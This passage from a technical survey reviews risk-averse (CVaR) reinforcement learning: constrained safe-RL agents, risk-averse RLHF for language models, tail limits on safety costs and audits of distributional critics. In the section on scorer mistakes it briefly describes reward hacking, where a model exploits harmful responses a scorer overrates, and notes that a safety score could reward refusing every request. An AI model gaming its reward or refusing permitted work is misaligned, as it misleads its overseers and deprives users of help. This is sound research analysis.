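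The Cantelli estimates stay equally precise as α shrinks if most episodes have some cost, as when a robot uses energy at every step. Measurements on one of the tasks matched this pattern. The paper acknowledges that the advantage disappears when costs are rarer than α. In the catastrophe example, f is 0.002, so 45% of batches of 400 episodes contain no catastrophe. The estimated mean, standard deviation and bound are all zero for those batches, while a batch with one catastrophe gives a bound of 499.

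Frequent costs do not make the estimate less noisy if the variance still comes from a rare event. Suppose every episode in the example also has a routine cost of 1. Then f is 1, but R for the squared cost is about 500 (1/0.002), so the estimate is as noisy as before. Treating R as a bounded constant, as the analysis does, obscures this case.

### Canary's results at α = 0.02

The paper compared five agents on three tasks with 30 seeds each, allowing at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forwards on a limited energy budget. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazards. IcyLake is a small grid with costly tiles. PPO, an ordinary policy gradient agent with no constraint, exceeded the limit in 31% to 69% of episodes. For the others, each cell shows the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, the share of seeds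 that kept this at or below 2%, and the reward:

| Agent | EcoAnt, limit 150 | PointGoal, limit 100 | IcyLake, limit 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPPO, a CVaR limit with a multiplier | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| CPO with a direct probability limit | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |

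If an agent meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.02, at most 2% of its episodes exceed the limit. The agents with CVaR constraints therefore failed to satisfy them in EcoAnt, and CPPO failed on average in all three tasks. This is good evidence that CVaR constraints are hard to enforce at a strict α. The paper does not report CVaR, so it is unclear how far the costs went over the limit.

Canary was the most reliable agent overall. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and had a higher average reward, though the difference is within the noise. Every Canary seed in EcoAnt and PointGoal finished in violation of the Cantelli constraint, but the policies still met the 2% target because the constraint is much stricter than the target. The paper's bound on violations during training gives no useful guarantee in these experiments, because it grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches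 1, and the experiments did not discount costs.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is the standard benchmark for constrained agents. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without touching hazards or walls.

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten of these tasks with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5, five seeds and 30 test episodes per seed. It had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC at zero. But a constraint only requires cost to stay within the limit, so the better comparison is return among agents whose mean cost was at most 25. SL-SAC had the highest return among those agents in four tasks, all velocity tasks.

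The paper constrained CVaR but reported mean cost. For costs that are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, so at α = 0.5 it is at most twice the mean. Any mean cost up to 12.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR within the limit of 25. By this test, SL-SAC's average results meet the CVaR limit in seven tasks and leave three open:

| Task | Mean cost | Highest possible CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
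| HopperVelocity | 12.53 | 25.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 16.93 | 33.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 19.17 | 38.3 |

Individual seeds can be unsafe even when these averages look safe. On HopperVelocity, the mean cost is 12.53, with a reported spread of 23.38 across seeds. At α = 0.05, the same guarantee would require a mean cost below 1.25, which SL-SAC achieved in only two tasks.

A CVaR limit at α = 0.5 is also a weak safety requirement, because on its own it allows up to half of all episodes to exceed the limit. Keswani and colleagues prove a tighter bound of 18% for costs whose tail is exponential or heavier and follows a generalised Pareto distribution. In their driving test, no agent met the limit of 0.1 on average, although SL-SAC and WCSAC came closest.

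McCarthy and colleagues report the CVaR of whole test episodes, which makes their results more informative. Their agent, ORAC, extends WCSAC with a different way of exploring. They shortened the episodes to 400 steps, set the cost limit to 10 and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. At α = 0.5, the results were:

| Agent | PointGoal1: reward | Mean cost | CVaR | PointButton1: reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
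|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with multiplier | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC, IQN tail average | 34.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| WCSAC, threshold form | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

The second row comes from a separate test with five seeds, while the other rows use ten. In PointGoal1, WCSAC with an IQN has a mean cost of 8.0, which is below the limit, but its CVaR of 14.3 is well above it. If only mean cost were reported, this result would count as a success.

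The threshold form, introduced by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with a learned threshold y instead of averaging the critic's tail quantiles. McCarthy and colleagues think it works better because the agent optimises an ordinary expectation. But in their maze it failed under every setting they tried, and they went back to the IQN average.

ORAC's advantage is small compared with the variation between seeds. In PointButton1, its CVaR was 9.6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so some seeds probably exceeded the limit. At α = 0.25, both ORAC (12.7) and WCSAC (11.4) had CVaRs above the limit in this task.

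A third test used α = 0.05 and had clearer results. In CityLearn, an agent heats and cools a building that has occasional power cuts, and the limit on temperature costs was 720. The risk-neutral agent had a CVaR of 861, against 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC. ORAC and WCSAC met the limit but had lower rewards, −1,299 and −1,418, compared with −606 for the risk-neutral agent.

### Underestimated costs and excessive caution

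Many of these agents are off-policy, meaning they learn from stored transitions, including those collected by older policies. This uses data efficiently, but such agents tend to underestimate costs. The actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to choose ones whose cost the critic underestimates. If ten actions all have a true cost of 10 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the lowest prediction averages 6.9. Bootstrapping then passes this error on to earlier states.

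In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) compared the critics' predictions with recorded costs in five navigation tasks. Early in training, the critics underestimated costs, and the agents exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues concluded that this bias, rather than the way the agents explored, was the main obstacle in tasks with infrequent costs.

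MICE, an earlier method from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), targets the same problem. It keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an artificial cost near them, which pushes the critic towards overestimating the risk there.

Overestimating costs has its own danger, which McCarthy and colleagues demonstrated in a version of the Guarded Maze with a cost limit of 5 and α = 0.05. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, so its mean cost is 4.7 when the guard appears in 15% of episodes. A limit on the mean allows the short route and a limit on CVaR rules it out. The table shows how many of ten seeds learned the long route:

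| Agent | Guard in 15% of episodes | Guard in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with multiplier | 0 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 6 | 3 |
| ORAC | 10 | 8 |

When WCSAC failed, it usually took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it enough to correct the error.

ORAC addresses this by using optimistic estimates only while collecting data. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For exploration, it raises the predicted reward and lowers each predicted cost quantile in proportion to this disagreement, then shifts the action in the direction that improves these adjusted estimates. The policy it deploys still learns from the ordinary risk-averse objective. If ORAC and WCSAC were equally reliable, a gap as large as either of those in the table would occur about 4% of the time.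 McCarthy and colleagues also added a small bonus reward on the maze's long route because agents had been getting stuck in a corner.

Optimism about costs can make training more dangerous, and ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. Li and colleagues designed the COX-Q agent to limit this danger. Where the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q explores towards higher reward. Otherwise, it looks for a direction that neither lowers the predicted reward nor raises the predicted cost, and it shortens any step that would take the predicted mean cost over the limit. It also combines the quantiles of five cost critics and, in some tasks, discards the lowest quantiles to avoid underestimating cost.

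The COX-Q experiments used ten seeds on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks. The cost limit was 10 for navigation, but the paper gives the velocity limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another. In the velocity tasks, COX-Q kept training costs near or below the limit, while other agents exceeded it in at least one task. In the navigation tasks, its exploration rule made little difference because reward and cost rarely conflicted.

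The driving results come from a single training run per agent, with 2,000 test episodes in each scenario. CAL is an off-policy agent with cautious cost estimates and no optimistic exploration:

| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC-style exploration | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
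| Intersection | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

In training, COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as the ORAC-style agent, but more than CAL in every scenario. In overtaking, the ORAC-style agent matched COX-Q's collision count largely because 44% of its test episodes ran out of time. All the agents far exceeded the cost limit of 0.01. Each unsafe event adds 10 to the cost, so the limit allows one per thousand episodes, but COX-Q had unsafe events in 0.7% to 5.2% of test episodes. Li and colleagues set the limit this low to keep the agents exploring under the constraint.

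### Whether the agent constrains the CVaR of an episode

A paper may state a limit on the CVaR of an episode's cost but train the agent on a different quantity. Four mismatches are worth checking for, besides the reporting of mean cost.

The actor's penalty averages the critic's CVaR over stored states, most of them partway through an episode, instead of measuring the CVaR of whole episodes. The critic predicts only future cost, so an agent that has already incurred a cost of 8 and expects 8 more appears to be within a limit of 10. Averaging over start states alone can still understate the risk. Suppose half of all starts are harmless and the other half have a 10% chance of a cost of 100. At α = 0.05, the CVaRs for the two kinds of start are 0 and 100, with an average of 50, but the worst 5% of all episodes cost 100 each. Zhang and Weng constrain this kind of average and describe it as the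 more cautious choice, because it is at least as large as the CVaR of a cost averaged across starts. But a real episode has only one start, and the average of the separate CVaRs can never exceed the CVaR of all episodes together.

**Discounted against undiscounted cost.** Limits usually refer to undiscounted episode costs, while critics predict discounted ones. If a robot incurs a total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a critic with γ = 0.99 predicts about 2.5 from the start. An agent that compares this prediction directly with a limit of 25 would tolerate ten times the intended cost. Li and colleagues convert the limit by multiplying it by

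(1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the episode length. This is correct for the mean cost if costs are spread evenly over time, but not for CVaR. Suppose every 400-step episode has a single cost of 10 at a random step, and γ = 0.975. The undiscounted CVaR is 10 at every α, exactly at a limit of 10, and the converted limit is 1. But the discounted CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2, because the critic counts early costs as worse than late ones. The agent would have to halve its costs to satisfy a limit that it already meets. SL-SAC combines the two kinds of cost, with a discounted critic for the actor and undiscounted costs for the multiplier. The multiplier can compensate for the difference in scale, but the actor still gives little weight to costs far in the future.

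SL-SAC's multiplier depends on recent episodes, but its policy changes every second step. A window of ten 1,000-step episodes spans 5,000 policy updates, so the penalty can reflect behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. These episodes also include random exploration, whereas the paper's test episodes do not.

In PointGoal1, WCSAC has a mean return of 5.5 and a mean cost of 3.2 in Keswani and colleagues' results, but a mean return of 33.8 and a mean cost of 5.0 in McCarthy and colleagues'. The tasks share a name, but the two groups used different cost limits and versions of WCSAC, and McCarthy and colleagues lengthened the simulator's time step to speed up training. Rankings within each paper may still hold, but the two papers' figures cannot be combined into a single ranking.

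## Trials in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model in two stages. People first compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Training maximises the average of

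G = r − β log(π/π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In language-model fine-tuning, an episode is one response, which gets its only score at the end. The text so far contains the whole history. All the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling. The agent faces little or no sequence of risky states, but this setting raises a new question of which outcomes the tail should contain.

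### Tails over prompts, responses or both

The tail can cover the worst responses to each prompt (averaged over prompts), the prompts with the worst mean scores, or the worst responses across all prompts. In the table's example, 10% of prompts are hard, α = 0.1, and any response not mentioned scores 0.

| Model's behaviour | Tail over responses | Tail over prompts | Tail over both |
|---|---|---|---|
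| Scores −6 every time on hard prompts | −0.6 | −6 | −6 |
| Scores −10 in a tenth of responses to every prompt | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Scores −10 in half of responses to hard prompts | −1 | −5 | −5 |

Each column favours a different model, so a claim that fine-tuning improved "the tail" needs to say which tail.

The conflict would disappear if a model could optimise its answer to each prompt separately. Without the penalty, giving the highest-scoring response every time maximises the mean and all three tails. With the penalty, a single policy still maximises them all, as long as the tail average includes the penalty. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and score 0 and 1, with β = 1, the policy with the highest mean G gives them probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and G is 0.62 for both. Since CVaR never exceeds the mean, this policy is also the best at every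 α. Tail objectives can still change a real model, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and its training stops before the optimum.

### Risk-averse RLHF

This work starts from RA-RLHF, which Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The model writes one response to each prompt in a batch, and only the lowest-scoring responses enter the update, so the tail covers variation in both prompts and responses. As in CeSoR, training starts with the full batch, and the share it keeps then falls linearly to α. In the settings the researchers compared, the share reached α after 95% of training, so a run with α = 0.2 used the worst 20% alone for only the last 5% of training.

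The update uses a critic trained on the responses it keeps as its baseline, whereas the CVaR policy gradient subtracts the quantile. This baseline can bias the update when whether a response falls in the tail depends on the model's sampling and not only on the prompt.

The main tests used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. It had to complete film reviews positively and finish toxic comments harmlessly. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts, where higher is better:

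| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

With three training runs per method, RA-RLHF's gain over RLHF is about twice its standard error on reviews and at least five times its standard error on the toxicity tasks. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

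For these figures, Chaudhary and colleagues ranked prompts by the prompts' own scores and averaged the scores of the responses to the worst ones. The figures are therefore not CVaRs of the model's outputs, and a vile response in one case out of twenty could go unnoticed in the average. RA-RLHF also beat RLHF over all prompts, which could not happen if RLHF had fully maximised the mean. Part of the gain may come from moving further from the reference model. RA-RLHF's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real positive reviews, was 47.4, against 44.3 for RLHF. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference model would help to separate this effect from that of risk aversion.

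### One model for several risk levels

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input. Their tail runs over responses to the same prompt. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, and assign each an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
2. Write 32 responses to each prompt with the model set to that α.
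3. Predict a threshold y for each prompt and α with a small separate network, and give each response the value y − (y − G)⁺/α, from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.
4. Adjust the threshold network and the language model to raise the average value.

The model's original weights stay frozen. Training adds five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, and a gating network uses α to set the proportions in which they are mixed. These additions increase the parameter count of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, by about 1%. Adjusting only the final layer worked almost as well, but stating α in the prompt was less reliable.

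The researchers tested levels of α that were absent from training. For each test prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, and they averaged the lowest α share of the scores (13 responses at α = 0.2). This average leaves out the penalty, so it differs slightly from the training objective. The results for Pythia-70M, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
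|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| No fine-tuning, α stated in prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.390 | −0.280 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
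| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The risk-conditioned model only matches the separately trained ones, so its advantage is that it does not need retraining for each α. Blending the outputs of two fixed-α models also avoids retraining, but it scored only 7.20 on safety at α = 0.2.

The comparison does not include ordinary RLHF, and the closest substitute is RA-RLHF at α = 0.9. The risk-conditioned model had a safety score of 8.54 at α = 0.2, compared with 5.57 for that substitute. On reviews, training at α = 0.9 greatly improved the score at α = 0.8 but left the worst fifth of responses worse than before fine-tuning.

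An adjustable α is useful for reviews, where training at α = 0.1 lowers the score at α = 0.8 from 0.91 to 0.79. It helps little on the safety task, because the model trained at α = 0.1 is nearly the best at both levels. But the safety score measures only harmfulness, so a model could score well by refusing every request.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on Pythia-2.8B. For the models without fine-tuning and the five fixed-α models, every safety score is exactly 0.05 higher than for Pythia-70M, every review score is 0.01 higher, and every toxicity score is 0.005 higher. Separate training runs would not normally differ so uniformly across 84 scores. The safety scores of the corresponding Llama-3.1-8B models are all 0.11 to 0.13 above those for Pythia-70M. Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern. It may be an error in preparing the tables, but until it is explained, the larger models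 add little independent evidence, and the Pythia-70M results need replication too.

### Tail objectives with verifiable rewards

In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. These verifiable rewards lead to blindness to success. If a model fails 40% of the time, its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0, because the worst 20% of its answers all receive 0. The CVaR stays at 0 even if the failure rate drops to 30%.

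*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding up the scores of several questions. For a bundle of five independent questions, the same improvement raises CVaR from 1.51 to 2.02. The objective is broader than CVaR, giving extra weight to the worst 20% of bundles, normal weight to the next 60%, and none to the best 20%.

GRPO, a common method, scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all of them are wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, against 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO. On the 2024 AIME competition, RiskPO scored 33.3% and DAPO 26.6%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

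On two easier mathematics benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Without bundling, RiskPO fell to 65.8%, below GRPO. Changing the tail to favour the best bundles also lowered RiskPO's score on one of these benchmarks, from 56% to about 54%. RiskPO's tail consists of hard questions, so these results concern reasoning ability and provide little evidence about preventing rare harm.

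### Tail limits on safety costs

Safe RLHF (2023) trains a separate cost model on judgements of harm and limits the mean cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the whole cost distribution with that of the reference model. Their method, RAD, samples responses from both models across prompts and sorts the costs. It then adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model's cost is lower, and the total must reach at least a set amount. Weighting only the highest quantiles turns this into a CVaR-type constraint. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and remained competitive on helpfulness.

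The sum leaves out quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 10, while the new model's is 0 in 99% of responses and 1,000 in the rest. The gaps add up to 9.9, which looks like a large improvement, but the CVaR at α = 0.01 has risen from 10 to 1,000. Chittepu and colleagues note that the measure alone does not guarantee that the new distribution is better at every quantile. In this example, weighting only the top 1% of costs would reveal the problem.

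### When the tail contains the scorer's mistakes

The designers of the mazes set the penalty for meeting the guard, but in RLHF a learned model assigns the scores. A tail objective concentrates training on the lowest scores, whether or not they are accurate.

Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the scorer gives low scores to 90% of these and to 2% of harmless responses. Only 31% of the low-scoring responses are then harmful. If training cuts harmful responses to 0.1% of the total and the scorer's error rates stay the same, that share falls to 4%. At α = 0.02, the tail consists entirely of low-scoring responses in both cases, so as harmful responses become rarer, training acts increasingly on harmless responses with mistakenly low scores. The model may learn to avoid harmless subjects that tend to receive low scores.

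A scorer can also err by rating harmful responses too highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimisation towards responses whose predicted reward is high but whose true value is not correspondingly high. A tail objective can encourage this too, because CVaR rises when the model replaces a low-scoring response with a harmful one that the scorer fails to detect.

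Verifiable rewards have the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the training objective depends only on how often the checker accepts an answer, so a wrong answer that passes counts as much as a correct one. Rejecting correct answers could be a particular problem for RiskPO. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers to that question always score 0, which moves the bundles containing it towards the tail, where they get extra weight.

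Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, account for uncertainty about the scorer by treating each response's score r as a distribution and replacing it with −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. With β = 1, a response that two equally credible scorers both rate 5 still scores 5, while one that they rate 10 and 0 scores 0.69. This penalises disagreement between scorers, whereas CVaR penalises variation between outputs, and neither corrects a mistake that all the scorers share.

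Liu and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same scorers. As a partial check, they had another language model rate the responses for safety. On the safety task at α = 0.2, the separately trained RA-RLHF model won 56% of comparisons with the risk-conditioned one, which broadly agrees with the original scores. But win rates do not measure the tail, and the trial had no human raters. Human raters would be useful because a scorer can give a muddled answer a high score. In one published example, the model set to α = 0.2 is asked how to poison a boss. It refuses, then advises the user to explain to the boss why the boss's decision made sense. This answer has the highest score of the four shown.

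### Harms too rare to sample

All these trials score single responses. They do not cover long conversations or agents that act over many steps, where the difference between static and nested CVaR would matter again. They also cannot show much about very rare harms.

Liu and colleagues' training settings produce about 2.6 million responses over a full run, so a one-in-a-million failure would appear two or three times. Even if CVaR were estimated perfectly, it would give this failure little weight, because at α = 0.1, the smallest level they trained on, it multiplies the failure's probability by at most ten, to one in 100,000. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such failures still matter when a deployed model answers billions of queries.

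Standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so progress slows as training succeeds and bad outputs become rarer. RePULSe trains a second model to find low-scoring outputs that the first could still produce, then lowers their probability while also maximising the mean reward.

One experiment with RePULSe used a small model that added at most two tokens (words or parts of words) to a single prompt, so the exact probability of an offensive output could be calculated. Standard training reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it with almost the same average reward. RePULSe can find outputs too rare for ordinary sampling, but only if the scorer gives them low scores.

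## Audits: do learned risk estimates match simulated outcomes?

Many risk-averse agents choose actions using the CVaR predicted by a critic. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) used this approach on simulated diabetes and HIV treatment, and found policies with a good CVaR faster than existing methods did. A good policy does not show that the critic's predictions are accurate, but in a simulator they can be checked against actual outcomes by running the policy many times from the same state. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) did this for 33 agents and found that most of the largest predicted differences in risk between actions were bigger than the simulated outcomes could support.

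### How the audit works

The audit looks for states where the critic predicts a trade-off in risk between the two actions with the highest predicted means. In a trade-off, neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, so choosing by CVaR can give a different action from choosing by the mean. The excess Wasserstein gap measures the size of the trade-off:

Δ = W1(Z₁, Z₂) − |μ₁ − μ₂|

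Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the return distributions of the two actions, μ₁ and μ₂ are their means, and W1 is the average absolute difference between their quantiles. The gap is how much the distributions differ beyond the difference in their means.

Suppose one action always returns 4 and the other returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their quantiles differ by 4 in the lower half and by 6 in the upper half, so W1, the average difference, is 5. The means differ by 1, so the gap between W1 and the difference in means is 4. If the second action returned 5 or 9 instead, W1 and the difference in means would both be 3, and the gap would be zero. Prasad proves that the gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. That action's CVaR is then at least as good at every α.

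The audit of each agent has four steps:

1. Run the agent with 5% random actions, collect 2,000 different states, and rank them by predicted gap.
2. Select 49 states, seven from each of seven bands that run from the top 0.5% of the ranking to the bottom half.
3. At each selected state, restore a saved copy of the game, force one of the two actions, and then follow the agent's greedy policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps pass. Do this 2,000 times for each action.
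4. Calculate the gap from the simulated returns and compare it with the predicted gap.

Prasad counts a predicted gap as refuted if it exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the simulated returns. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the simulated gap is larger than chance would produce between two halves of a single action's returns. Both tests correct for the number of states. A gap may therefore still exist when the prediction is refuted as too large, and a confirmed trade-off may differ in size from the prediction. The median smallest detectable gap was about 0.07.

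### Results on three small games

The agents played MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, which are simplified Atari games with some randomness. Fifteen agents used QR-DQN, nine used IQN, and nine used C51, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns. The table shows the share of predicted gaps that the tests refuted:

| Critic | Breakout, top 2% | Breakout, rest | Seaquest, top 2% | Seaquest, rest | Asterix, top 2% | Asterix, rest |
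|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 20% | 84% | 15% | 66% | 5% |
| C51 | 81% | 10% | 95% | 16% | 57% | 5% |
| IQN | 64% | 7% | 79% | 7% | 40% | 8% |

The tests did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of critic and game. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the agent had already lost the ball, so all 2,000 runs gave the same return. The critics still predicted gaps as large as 0.44 in such states.

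Small predicted gaps are hard to refute, so the lower refutation rates further down the ranking do not show better accuracy. Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predicted gaps among its audited states. The tests then refuted 81% of the top predictions, compared with 79% before shuffling, so the critics assigned their largest predicted gaps to states no better than chance.

However, this comparison and the correlations are less informative than they look, because the games contain so few real trade-offs under greedy play. If the true gap is close to zero everywhere, no set of predictions can correlate strongly with it, and shuffling them makes little difference. The audit gives good evidence that the critics predict trade-offs that don't exist, but it cannot establish from these games whether they would miss a real one.

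Prasad attributes the false alarms to bootstrapping from a changing policy with a neural network, which all three critics do. More training did not remove them. In Breakout, the refutation rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score nearly doubled. The errors also differed between seeds. When agents trained with other seeds evaluated the same state, they typically predicted only about 4% of the original gap. Ranking states by predicted gap selects the largest of these errors, so the predictions a user would notice first are the least reliable.

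The tests also refuted all 14 top predictions from a pretrained QR-DQN agent for the full Atari version of Breakout. In Seaquest, they could refute only 2 of 14 because the predicted gaps were so small. These agents had trained without the random action repeats that Prasad used in the audit, so the audit did not test whether they could learn that randomness.

The study has a single author, but Prasad released the code and the audits cost less than $9 in computing time, so other researchers can repeat them.

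### A control task with known risks

An audit might confirm nothing because it cannot detect real risk. To rule this out, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g, which ranges from 0 to 2. Both actions have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk.

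The same procedure confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and g was 0 in the other four. The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was 0.92. The QR-DQN critic's CVaR identified the safer action in 99% to 100% of the states where the simulated CVaRs clearly differed. In a harder version with gambles as small as 0.05, the tests confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at each size, and the correlation was 0.89.

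The control shows that the audit can detect real risk and that a QR-DQN critic can learn it. But in the control, the agent sees the size of each gamble and gets the result at once, so the critic can learn the difference between the two actions directly from the rewards. By contrast, a car that drives too fast may crash only many steps later, so the critic has to learn that risk by bootstrapping. Prasad acknowledges that the study has no ground truth for faint risks that depend on how the game unfolds.

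### Whether the predicted CVaR leads to safer choices

Prasad also tested whether predicted CVaR is useful for decisions. Among the top 2% of states, the test used those where the simulated CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed. It compared choosing the action with the better predicted CVaR with choosing the one that has the higher predicted mean. Regret is how far the chosen action's simulated CVaR falls below that of the safer action. The results at α = 0.1 were:

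| Critic and game | States | Safer action chosen by CVaR | Safer action chosen by mean | Regret, CVaR | Regret, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

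With QR-DQN, using CVaR helped in Breakout, hurt in Seaquest and made little difference in Asterix. With an IQN critic, CVaR also helped in Breakout (79% against 42%), but it was no better than chance in Seaquest and worse than the mean in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether a critic's CVaR would help.

The samples are small. C51's disadvantage in Breakout amounts to a single state. QR-DQN's 34% in Seaquest is 12 states out of 35, and coin tosses would score that low or lower about 4.5% of the time. At α = 0.25 the share was 24%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. These calculations treat the states as independent, although many come from the same agent.

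CVaRs can differ in games with no confirmed trade-offs for two reasons. One action may be better at every quantile, in which case the true mean also favours the safer action, and a wrong choice by predicted mean reflects an error in the predicted mean. Alternatively, the trade-off may be too small for the gap test to confirm but concentrated in the tail. If the gap is 0.07, the action with the lower mean can still have a CVaR up to 0.35 higher at α = 0.1, because half the gap could lie entirely within the worst tenth of outcomes (0.035/0.1). Several of the regrets in the table are within this range, so the absence of confirmed trade-offs does not rule out differences that matter for CVaR.

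The regret of 1.36 in Breakout is well above 0.35. In many of those states, the action with the higher predicted mean probably also had the lower true mean. If so, part of CVaR's advantage in Breakout came from errors in the predicted means rather than from accurate information about risk.

### Ensembles, CVaR training and recalibration

Prasad tried three fixes, with three seeds per game. The first trained a QR-DQN agent to choose actions by CVaR at α = 0.25. The tests still refuted 88% to 98% of the top predictions and did not confirm any trade-offs.

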